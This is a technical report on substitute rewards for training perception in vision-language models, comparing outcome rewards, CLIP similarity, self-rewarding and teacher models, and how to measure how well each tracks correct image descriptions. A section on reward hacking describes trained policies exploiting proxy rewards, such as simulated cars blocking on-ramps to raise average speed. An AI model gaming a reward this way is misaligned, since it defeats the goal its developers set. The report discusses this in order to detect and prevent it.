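# Substitute rewards for visual perception when ground-truth labels are missing: CLIP similarity, self-rewarding and teacher models

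## Why rewarding correct answers does little for perception

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and solve geometry problems from diagrams. Most consist of an image encoder, which turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, a small adaptor, and an ordinary language model. The adaptor, often a single linear layer, maps the vectors into a form the language model can take in. The language model then writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

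To answer a question about an image, a model has to read the image correctly, which researchers call perception, and then reason correctly from what it has read. Developers commonly train both abilities at once by rewarding correct final answers, but this improves reasoning more than perception. Rewarding perception directly requires a correct record of what each training image shows, and such records seldom exist outside artificial tasks. Researchers have therefore turned to substitute scores in place of a check against such records.

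### Training on answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each response by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the known one. A match earns 1 and a mismatch 0, often with a small extra reward for following a required layout. The part of the reward that depends only on the final answer is called the outcome reward. This method is practical because developers need only questions with known answers. As Xiao, Xu and colleagues note in *Perception-R1* (2025), it also avoids the need for a separate reward model, which the model in training might learn to exploit.

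The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which came out of DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project on text-only mathematics. For each image and question the model samples a group of G responses, typically five or eight. If response i has reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the G rewards in the group and σ their standard deviation. (Some versions leave out the division.) Suppose a group of five contains two correct answers. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. The training step raises the probability of the tokens in the first two responses and lowers it for the tokens in the other three, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule and, usually, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model keep the changes small. When all five answers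 are right, or all five wrong, the rewards have no spread and the outcome reward teaches nothing.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a response reads the diagram correctly but later makes a multiplication error, training pushes the probabilities of both steps in the same direction.

### Putting the description first

An ordinary response mixes perception with reasoning, which makes it hard to reward one without the other. Several groups therefore impose a fixed layout. *Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a detailed caption of the image between one pair of tags, then its reasoning between a second pair, then the answer. In one example, the image is a table of eight named queries with a p-value for each, and the question is how many values are below 0.50. The model copies out all eight names and values, picks the four below the threshold,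 and answers "four". *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order but requires the first part to contain everything needed to answer the question, so that the model can reason without looking at the image again. Papers call this first part the caption, the perception or the visual reasoning. This report uses "description" for all three.

A reward can target the description once it is separate, but the description may not reveal everything the model has seen. In *VRIQ*, a benchmark of IQ-style picture puzzles, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) point out that a model may use a detail that it leaves out of its description, and that a reasoning model may do part of its computation before it writes the description. In practice, the gap between what models see and what they describe looks modest. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four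 models describe images without seeing the question and then answer from their own descriptions. Average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when the models answered from the image.

### How weak the signal is

Rewarding the answer is not as good as rewarding the description, because a model can describe an image correctly and still answer wrongly, or describe it wrongly and still answer correctly.

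When only the answer is rewarded, a correct description gets no reward if the reasoning then fails. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared models' descriptions of 209 puzzles with human-verified references. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model of a size many of these training studies use, described 62% of the puzzles correctly but solved only 69% of those, so nearly a third of its correct descriptions would have gone unrewarded. That share was 9 to 12% for the strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

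A model can also misdescribe an image and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) gave models 150 puzzles from logic tests and found perception errors in 29% of the correct answers from Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model. Xiao and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasons about a right triangle that is not in the figure, then guesses the correct answer. An outcome reward gives this response full credit despite the misreading. The version trained on answers alone still refers to things that are not in the figure.

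The *VRIQ* percentages can be converted into counts to estimate roughly how closely correct descriptions and correct answers go together. By these counts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly after about 90 of 130 correct descriptions and about 18 of 79 wrong ones. The Pearson correlation is about 0.45, where 1 means that the two always coincide and 0 that they have no linear relation. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly after 163 of 179 correct descriptions and 27 of 30 wrong ones, and the correlation is close to 0. The second correlation should be read with caution, because the grading treats a missing detail as a failure, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a description marked as failed may still have been adequate. Even so, a correct answer from a strong model is poor evidence that its description was complete and correct.

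Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, measured how strongly the outcome reward correlates with correct reasoning and with correct perception. They tested two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, on two synthetic puzzles, graph colouring and Sudoku, for which they knew the exact content of every image. They sampled 2,500 responses for each pairing of model and puzzle. The reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with whether the reasoning was correct given the model's own description of the image, but at only 0.34 to 0.43 with whether that description was correct. Their explanation is that perception affects the reward only when the reasoning that follows is also correct, whereas reasoning determines the answer more directly. Consistent with this, reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than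 perception in all four pairings.

These findings cover only two small models and two puzzles, but evidence from ordinary benchmarks supports them. Yang and colleagues estimated what share of a model's errors disappear when it receives a stronger model's description of the image. Reinforcement learning tended to help less when that share was larger. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, followed three families of published models through their training stages. Average benchmark scores rose at every stage, but a stricter vision score did not rise consistently. That score counts a question only if the model gets it right with the image and wrong with a black square in its place. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that rewarding answers can also increase the mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer, even while accuracy improves.

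An outcome reward can still teach perception when the questions require it. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained models on geometry questions with every image replaced by a blank grey canvas. When tested with real images, a 3B model (3 billion parameters) still showed about half of the improvement that training on real images gave, and a 7B model showed nearly four fifths, so much of the usual gain had not come from looking at the images. They next built coordinate plots with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?", which nobody can answer reliably without finding the point. Training with the same kind of reward, for a correct answer and a correct format, raised a 7B model's accuracy on new and denser plots from 0.425 to 0.875. When they added a caption that revealed the answer, the gain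 shrank by nearly two thirds.

So the outcome reward teaches perception when the answer depends on little else. *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to real photographs. The researchers used another model to judge Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on three visual mathematics sets, and it attributed 86.9% of them to misread images. They therefore trained the model on simple questions about visible details before giving it questions that needed long reasoning. The finished model scored 74.5% on RealWorldQA, a test of everyday perception, up from 70.9%. But they generated the simple questions from images with detailed captions, which most training sets lack, and most of the questions developers want a model to solve require long reasoning as well as perception.

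### Turning up the weight on the description

Perception may also lag for a reason unrelated to the reward, which is that descriptions are short. In the graph-colouring responses of Qwen3-VL-2B, the description made up 2.2% of the tokens before reinforcement learning and 1.5% after it. GRPO averages over tokens, so nearly all of each update acts on the reasoning. If length is the cause, giving the description tokens more weight should help. It does help in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked solutions. With the best weight, Wu and colleagues gained 10.0 to 13.8 points of final accuracy in that setting.

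They then tried the same thing in reinforcement learning. They split the GRPO objective into an average over the description tokens, weighted by λ, and an average over the reasoning tokens, weighted by 1 − λ. This multiplies the advantage of each description token by λ times the length of the response divided by the length of the description. If the description fills 2.2% of the response, λ = 0.5 makes the advantage of each description token about 23 times as large as normal.

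| Weight on the description (λ) | End-to-end accuracy (%) | Perception accuracy (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 18.8 | 22.6 | 31.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 29.8 |
| 0.2 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 18.8 |

End-to-end accuracy is the share of puzzles solved from the image, perception accuracy the share of descriptions that match the true graph exactly, and reasoning accuracy the share solved when the model receives the correct description. All three fell at every weight, and perception fell furthest. The last row also shows how loosely answer and description hang together on this task. The model solved 13.2% of the puzzles but described only 2.2% of them correctly, so at least five in six of its correct answers followed a wrong description. (A colouring can be valid even if the model has missed an edge.)

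*From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how giving observations extra weight can backfire. When a response fails because of its reasoning, its advantage is negative, so training makes even a correct observation in it less likely, and extra weight strengthens this effect. Extra weight also further reinforces a misreading in a response that reaches the right answer by luck. On this task, the correlation between the outcome reward and a correct description was only about 0.35.

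The test covers one model on one type of puzzle, with a single run reported for each weight. With 500 test puzzles, the drop in end-to-end accuracy from 18.8% to 17.8% could be chance, but the drops in perception accuracy are too large for that. The collapse at λ = 0.5 may also be partly due to the size of the updates, which could destabilize training even with a good reward. A companion run gives stronger evidence that the reward is the problem. In that run, Wu and colleagues left the token weights alone and added a reward for correct descriptions, checked against the true graphs. Perception accuracy rose to 25.4% and end-to-end accuracy to 22.4%.

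More selective weighting can work. Han and colleagues compare each token's internal features with averages from the better and the worse responses, then weight the token by how well it matches the group its own response belongs to. This raised the average over six benchmarks by 1.86 to 2.39 points. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, VPPO, which concentrates updates on the tokens that depend most on the image, beat plain GRPO by an average of 0.8 points for a 2B model and 0.5 for a 4B model. The perception reward from *Vision-SR1* beat plain GRPO by 1.4 and 1.2 points. On PerceptionBench, the benchmark in that set that tests perception most directly, the reward gained 2.4 and 3.4 points and the weighting gained 1.5 and 0.2. The differences are small and come from single training runs, but they favour changing the reward over redistributing it. Yang and colleagues also found that strengthening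 either approach did not reliably bring larger gains on the benchmarks where perception had the most room to improve.

### Why labels are rare, and what stands in for them

To reward a description directly, a developer needs a perception label, which is a correct record of everything in the image that matters for the task. Synthetic tasks need no separate labeling, because the program draws each image from text, such as a list of edges or a grid of digits, and that text serves as the label.

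A photograph has no such source text. Endless true statements apply to it, and the ones that matter depend on the question. Some of its content can hardly be put into words. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues wanted reference descriptions for their 603 natural-image puzzles. They first excluded two spatial categories, then kept only 209 of the remaining 395 puzzles because text could not describe the others without losing needed detail or giving away the solution. A model then drafted each description and a person checked it. Training sets are far larger. Li and colleagues train on about 47,000 examples from 24 datasets, and Xia and colleagues on 272,600. These sets come with answers, but paying people to describe every image would be slow and expensive.

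There are three kinds of substitute reward. The lightest uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to map images and text to vectors in the same space. The reward is the cosine similarity between the image and description vectors.

In self-rewarding, a solver tries to answer the question from the image description alone. The solver is usually the model being trained. The description receives a reward if the solver reaches the known answer.

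The last family uses a teacher model, normally stronger than the one being trained. Either the teacher produces its own account of the image, and a program or another model checks the description against it, or the teacher receives both the image and the description and evaluates the description directly.

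## Measuring how well a substitute reward tracks perception

Before training on a substitute reward, a developer can test it on images with perception labels. The model to be trained answers questions about these images several times, and each complete response is called a rollout. A program scores the description in each rollout twice, once against the label and once with the candidate reward. The reward-perception correlation, r, is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores.

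The check takes little compute compared with training. In the puzzle experiments of Wu and colleagues, one reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-VL-2B took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs for graph colouring and about 50 hours for Sudoku. Running a trained model on the test puzzles took about half an hour on a single GPU.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 1,000 descriptions, of which 250 are right, and a pass-or-fail reward gives these results:

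| | Reward passes it | Reward fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description is right | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Description is wrong | 225 | 525 | 750 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

For two yes-or-no scores, Pearson's formula needs only the counts in the table:

r = (200 × 525 − 50 × 225) / √(250 × 750 × 425 × 575) ≈ 0.44

The reward passes 80% of the right descriptions and 30% of the wrong ones. Because wrong descriptions are three times as common, more than half of the descriptions it passes (225 of 425) are wrong.

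Even with the same pass rates, r depends on how often the model's descriptions are right. If only 5% were right, r would fall to 0.23, because nearly nine in ten of the descriptions that passed would be wrong. A fair comparison of two rewards therefore needs the same responses for both, and an r measured on one model may not hold for another.

The margin of error on the correlation also depends on sample size. For an r of 0.44, the 95% margin is roughly ±0.05 with 1,000 independent descriptions and about ±0.16 with 100. Descriptions of the same image are not independent, so the real margins are somewhat wider.

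### Two puzzles with known labels

Wu and colleagues ran this check on the graph-colouring and Sudoku puzzles described earlier. For graph colouring, a program draws a random graph with seven to nine nodes, and the model has to colour the nodes with as few colours as possible so that no two connected nodes share a colour. The label is the list of edges. For Sudoku, the program fills part of a 9 × 9 grid with images of handwritten digits, and the label is the grid as text. A description counts as right only if it matches the label exactly.

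The two models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, could barely read or solve either puzzle at first. The researchers fine-tuned them on 2,000 worked solutions per puzzle before reinforcement learning.

The researchers compared the outcome reward with CLIP similarity, a self-reward and a teacher reward. For the self-reward, the model tries N times to solve the puzzle again from its description alone, and the reward is the share of these attempts, called secondary rollouts, that succeed. They tried N = 1, as in the original *Vision-SR1* method, and N = 4. For the teacher reward, Gemini 3 Flash reads the image and writes its own edge list or grid, and a program compares the model's description with Gemini's version.

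The table gives r for each reward:

| Reward | Graph colouring, Qwen3-VL-2B | Graph colouring, InternVL3.5-2B | Sudoku, Qwen3-VL-2B | Sudoku, InternVL3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.348 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.425 |
| CLIP similarity | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Self-reward, N = 1 | 0.320 | 0.373 | 0.466 | 0.457 |
| Self-reward, N = 4 | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.713 | 0.698 |
| Teacher | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.749 | 0.720 |

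CLIP similarity is nearly useless on both puzzles. Wu and colleagues suggest that it is too coarse to detect a missing edge or a wrong digit.

The paper describes the self-reward with one secondary rollout (N = 1) as a modest improvement on the outcome reward, but it is better only on Sudoku. On graph colouring it is slightly worse for both models. Small gaps in either direction are unsurprising, because the two rewards measure nearly the same thing. Both record whether a single attempt at reasoning succeeded, so both depend on luck. The attempt behind the outcome reward uses the description and the image, while the one behind the self-reward uses only the description. One secondary rollout therefore adds computation but gives a signal about as weak as the outcome reward, which is already available. With four secondary rollouts, r rises to between 0.66 and 0.71, because averaging evens out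 some of the luck.

The teacher's lead over the self-reward depends on the puzzle. On graph colouring, the teacher reaches an r of about 0.96, against 0.66 to 0.67 for the self-reward at N = 4. On Sudoku the two are close, at 0.72 to 0.75 and 0.70 to 0.71. Because the program compares descriptions with the teacher's reading, correct descriptions fail when the teacher misreads the image. If the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the student's, its r on Sudoku suggests that it copies about six or seven grids in ten without error, compared with more than nine graphs in ten. A strong model's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to its value as a teacher, which a developer can test directly on the labelled images.

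### Whether a higher r brings better perception

Wu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that r predicts the results of training. They mixed the outcome reward with a reward for matching the true label, in proportions from 0 to 100%, and mixtures with a higher r produced larger gains in perception accuracy. They also trained Qwen3-VL-2B on graph colouring with each of three rewards (the self-reward at N = 1, the teacher reward and the true labels), mixed equally with the outcome reward. Again, rewards with a higher r led to higher perception accuracy after training. They did not train with CLIP similarity or with four secondary rollouts, so the evidence for substitute rewards comes from one weak reward and one nearly perfect one, tested on a single puzzle.

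Other research gives reason to doubt offline scores in general, although most of it concerns text and uses standard benchmarks, which test whether a reward model (a model trained or prompted to score responses) picks the better of two responses. *R-Align* (2026) compared the benchmark accuracy of several reward models with the performance of the language models trained on them, and found a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which also checks the reward model's reasons for its verdict, reached a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's benchmark score matters, but so does how well the reward model matches the model being trained.

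Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found a similar problem with images. They trained two small scoring heads on different halves of the same set of altered captions. The heads were almost equally accurate on one reward benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%, but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations (statements about things the image does not show). When the researchers used their reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a vision-language model, benchmark accuracy did not predict which reward model would pick best.

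They then retrained a head on the vision-language model's own responses, which an automatic checker had sorted into right and wrong. Picking captions with this head cut the hallucination rate by 5.1 points compared with the model's default caption. Yet its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two heads trained on altered captions. The checker that supplied the labels also measured the hallucinations, so the gain may be narrower than it looks. Even so, the result supports testing a reward on responses from the model it will train. Wu and colleagues measured r this way, which a benchmark of other models' responses does not allow.

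### Only differences within a group count

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so anything that raises or lowers the reward for the whole group cancels out. A correlation (r) calculated across all images still includes these effects and can be badly misleading.

Suppose half of the images are easy and half are hard. The model describes the easy ones correctly 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time. A reward passes 90% of the descriptions of easy images and 10% of those of hard images, chosen at random. The pooled r is 0.64, about the same as for the self-reward with four secondary rollouts. Within a group, however, the reward is unrelated to correctness, so training on it would teach the model nothing about perception.

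The remedy is to subtract the group mean from both scores before correlating them:

r_within = corr(Rᵢ − R̄, Cᵢ − C̄)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for description i, Cᵢ is 1 if the description is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R̄ and C̄ are the means over its group. Subtracting these means can also raise the correlation. If CLIP gives higher similarities to photographs than to diagrams whatever the description says, the pooled r will understate CLIP's value for GRPO.

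*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared overall and within-prompt correlations on text. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given. In a smaller test of five judge models, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every model.

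The choice of responses can inflate the correlation further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar responses apart. A perception test that includes obviously bad descriptions will likewise overstate how well a reward tracks perception.

Landesberg estimates that when a judge chooses among four responses, it needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to gain half of the possible improvement and about 0.76 to gain three quarters. These estimates apply to choosing among finished text responses. Landesberg trained no models, so these figures are not thresholds for a perception reward.

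Even a reward with a good r can leave many groups without a signal. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures this with the share of prompts for which the reward varies within the group. If a reward passes each description with probability p, the expected share for a group of G descriptions is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With p = 0.1 and G = 5, the reward would vary in only 41% of groups. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward variance strongly predicted how much the reward rose during training, while accuracy alone sometimes did not. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences but provides no signal when all the rewards are equal.

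Ties are common when a judge scores each response alone. GPT-5 gave the same score to two responses in about two thirds of Landesberg's comparisons. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in machine translation, where judges gave top marks to translations of very different quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 56% of pairs correctly when it scored each translation separately and 70% when it was given the whole group at once. It is not yet known whether judging image descriptions as a group would help as much.

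Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify the reward's mistakes. Suppose all five descriptions in a group are wrong and the reward passes one of them. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the passed description gets an advantage of +2.0, compared with +1.22 for each passed description in a group with two passes. A rare false pass on a hard image is therefore reinforced unusually strongly, so a developer should keep all-wrong groups in the sample even though they contain no correct description.

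Wu and colleagues pooled their 2,500 rollouts for each model and puzzle, so their table does not separate the two kinds of correlation. This matters most for Sudoku, where the teacher and the self-reward at N = 4 have almost the same r. When the teacher misreads a grid, every description of it usually fails, so the group's rewards have no spread and do not affect training. With the self-reward, luck in the secondary rollouts can put a wrong description above a right one in the same group. The teacher may therefore be the better training signal on Sudoku, but Wu and colleagues trained with neither reward on that puzzle, so this remains untested.

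### After the model adapts

The test measures the correlation r on responses the model gives before it has trained on the reward. Training then reinforces responses that the reward scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, so the correlation may no longer hold. Raising a reward without improving what it is meant to measure is called reward hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this breakdown. It calls a substitute an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 under some starting policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions). Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as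 long as everyone drives normally, but a policy trained to maximize it learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. In all five test environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated at the start, and unrestricted training made the true reward worse.

They also prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

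Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy, and χ² measures how far the trained policy has moved from it. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ². The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.94 when r is 0.35, about 0.70 when r is 0.71, and 0.28 when r is 0.96. A model trained on a reward with a higher r can therefore change more before the guarantee is lost. When r is low, the developer has to keep the model close to its starting point, for example with a stronger penalty for drifting. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes a more cautious approach and trains against the worst proxy consistent with a given r. This method gave better worst-case results than that of Laidlaw and colleagues in several environments.

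The same failure can occur with image descriptions. In *CapRL++* (2026), a 3B model trained with GRPO on a small judge model's scores wrote worse captions than before. The runs by Wu and colleagues lasted only 100 steps, which may have been too short for such problems to appear. A developer can guard against them by setting aside some labelled images and periodically remeasuring r on fresh responses during training. If the reward keeps rising while r falls, the model is probably exploiting the reward.

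### Photographs and other natural images

An exact match works for an edge list, but two good descriptions of a street scene may hardly share a sentence, so the label for a natural image has to be a judgement. One workable criterion is whether the description is accurate and contains everything needed to answer the question. Wu and colleagues had a judge model apply this criterion when they moved to real images, but they had no labels for those images and could not measure r.

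People can label a small sample of descriptions, but they should not see the reward's scores. If the reward passes few descriptions, labelling equal numbers of passed and failed ones makes better use of the annotators' time, but the results must then be reweighted by the true pass rate before calculating the correlation, r. A hundred judgements can distinguish a reward with an r of 0.35 from one with 0.70, but not 0.65 from 0.70. Measuring the correlation within groups requires several descriptions of each image. Sixty images with five descriptions each would take 300 judgements and give a margin of error of about 0.1 at best.

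*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) shows why a judge should be tested on descriptions from the model due for training. The benchmark contains about 104,000 sentences from machine-written captions, each labelled by humans as correct or incorrect. Models are scored on how well they detect the errors, with 100 for perfect separation of correct and incorrect sentences and 50 for guessing. TripletCLIP, a variant of CLIP, averaged 52.0, Qwen3-VL-30B 68.2, GPT-5 77.9 and Gemini 3 Pro 79.8. The order is similar to that of CLIP and the teacher on the puzzles. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.2 on captions by an older Qwen model and only 54.2 on its own captions, on which no detector scored above 62.2. A judge that works well for a weak model may be of little use for a strong one, whose errors are subtler. A developer can still use a public set like this to rule out very poor judges before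 paying for new labels.

A reward that agrees only modestly with human judgments can still improve a model. *VCap* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) compared its caption reward with human verdicts on 500 images, each with captions from five models. For a given pair of captions, the reward agreed with the human ranking 61.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even so, training an 8B model on this reward raised its average on CapMAS, a caption benchmark, from 77.9 to 81.5, and to 83.5 after a second round with better reference captions. Human annotators also ranked the final model's captions best on average. Random errors can partly cancel over many training steps, whereas a small systematic preference, such as one for long descriptions, can grow, so it helps to check which descriptions the reward gets wrong as well as how many.

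The other option is to use synthetic images close to the task. A program can draw charts from tables, pages from text files or diagrams from lists of geometric facts. It can produce thousands of labelled images with little effort, enough to measure the within-group correlation precisely and repeat the test during training. But these images may be easier than the real ones, or difficult in a different way. The same teacher had an r of 0.96 on drawn graphs and about 0.75 on grids of handwritten digits, although those two tasks are more similar to each other than either is to reading a photograph. A few dozen hand-labelled real images can show whether the ranking of the rewards still holds.

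## Scoring a description by its CLIP similarity to the image

CLIP similarity takes the least compute of the substitute rewards. It indicates whether a description fits the image as a whole, but it seems to be a poor test of details, since its correlations on the graph and Sudoku puzzles are near zero.

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text by cosine similarity:

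s(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

where v is the image vector and t the text vector. As Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, the loss rewards each image for matching its own text better than the other texts in the batch. For image i it is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and text j, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. A second loss does the same for each text against all the images.

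Similarities between images and captions usually fall between 0 and 0.4, so many researchers multiply them by 2.5 to fill the range from 0 to 1. The result is called CLIPScore.

Scoring with CLIP takes very little computation. *L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) timed a standard CLIP model at 226 milliseconds for 128 image-caption pairs on a single consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring eight descriptions for each of 128 images takes about two seconds. By comparison, a full training step in the graph-colouring runs of Wu and colleagues took about 18 minutes on four much larger cards. CLIP also doesn't need secondary rollouts, a teacher or a known answer.

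The CLIP score also doesn't depend on the question. A description of a street gets the same score whether the question is about the weather or a number plate, so the reward cannot give more credit for the details needed to answer it.

### The PeBR-R1 recipe

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Before Reasoning*, used a CLIP reward in training PeBR-R1, a model based on Qwen2.5-VL. They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, then ran one stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded descriptions and a second that rewarded answers.

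The perception stage used only the roughly 36,000 questions that the model had answered correctly in all eight trial attempts, to avoid cases in which a correct description leads to a wrong answer. A reward for the description provides a training signal on these questions, where an outcome reward provides none. The drawback is that the model probably already describes many of these images well enough.

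The reward has four parts:

R = 0.4 r_clip + 0.4 r_keyword + 0.1 r_format + 0.1 r_length

- **CLIP:** r_clip = min(1, s / 0.4), where s is the similarity according to FG-CLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training in matching phrases to details. Dividing by 0.4 is the same as multiplying by 2.5, so this is CLIPScore with a ceiling of 1. Raising the similarity above 0.4 earns nothing more.
- **Keywords:** A teacher model, Seed1.5-VL, describes each image in advance. The researchers extract keywords for objects, numbers, attributes and spatial relations, and discard samples for which the teacher's answer was wrong. The reward is the share of these keywords that appear in the model's description.
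- **Format:** The response earns 1 if it follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.
- **Length:** r_length = min(1, 512 / L), where L is the length of the response, so the reward falls once a response exceeds 512 tokens.

Suppose a response has the right layout and an acceptable length, and its description has a CLIP similarity of 0.32 and contains four of the five keywords. The CLIP and keyword rewards are both 0.8, each with a weight of 0.4, so the total is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.84.

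The keyword reward can register a wrong number or a missing object, which CLIP often cannot. But it only counts the keywords that the description includes and doesn't penalize false statements. It also takes more compute than CLIP alone, because the teacher has to process every training image once.

During the perception stage, the average CLIP reward rose from about 0.78 to 0.91, which corresponds to a rise in similarity from roughly 0.31 to 0.36. The average keyword reward rose from about 0.86 to 0.93. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 71.4%. The difference persisted after the reasoning stage, when the model scored 76.0%, compared with 74.3% for a version that had skipped the perception stage.

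These results don't show that CLIP helped. Chen and colleagues tested the training stages and the length term separately, but did not run the perception stage without the CLIP reward or without the keywords.

The two rewards have equal weights, but their influence on training depends on how much they vary within a group. With this formula, a 0.01 difference in similarity changes the total by 0.01, whereas missing one keyword in five changes it by 0.08. If the descriptions of an image have similar CLIP scores, which of them training reinforces depends largely on the keyword scores, and the CLIP scores matter mainly when the keyword scores tie.

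One of the paper's examples also suggests that the improvement came from the keyword reward. The image is a bar chart of counterfeit banknotes and coins over six years, and the question asks how many bars are below 40. Before the perception stage, the model's description gave no values, and it answered two. Afterwards, the description listed all twelve values, and the model correctly answered three. The keyword reward gives credit for exact numbers, while a standard CLIP text encoder would reach its input limit at about the first of the twelve values.

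### A test of the CLIP term alone

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using video. It trains a 7B model to speak as a film character in response to a clip. The model first describes the scene, then reasons, then speaks. The CLIP reward is the highest similarity between the description and any frame in a sample from the clip. Three other rewards score the layout of the output, the similarity of the spoken line to a reference line, and the usefulness of the description and reasoning. Usefulness is measured by how much the description and reasoning raise the probability that a fixed copy of a model gives to the reference line.

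GPT-5-mini graded the results. With all four rewards, the model scored 74.25 for visual grounding (how well its response fits what the video shows) and averaged 73.13 over three criteria. Removing the CLIP reward lowered these scores to 73.03 and 72.44. Removing the usefulness reward instead lowered them more, to 70.92 and 69.9.

CLIP may therefore have added about a point, but each figure comes from a single training run. When Wu and colleagues repeated one of their Sudoku runs five times, the final accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The tasks and measures differ, but a gain of 1.2 points in one run could easily be due to chance.

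Wang and colleagues convert each reward to an advantage within its group before adding the advantages up, so apart from the chosen weights, a reward with a tiny spread counts as much as one with a large spread. If five descriptions have similarities of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303, 0.304 and 0.305, the best gets a CLIP advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41, the same as if the similarities were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. This stops larger rewards from outweighing CLIP, but it also makes meaningless differences in the third decimal place affect training as much as large differences would.

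### Why small errors barely change the score

CLIP's weakness with details follows from its training. The wrong texts in each batch are captions of other images, and most describe something unrelated. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.15 to each of 999 others, with temperature τ = 0.01. The loss is then about 0.0003, which leaves almost nothing to learn from that image. A caption of the same image with one wrong number might score 0.299, but such captions rarely appear in the batch.

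In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues give a more formal version of the argument. When the wrong texts are independent captions of other images, the ideal score for image x and text y is, up to a constant for each image,

log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

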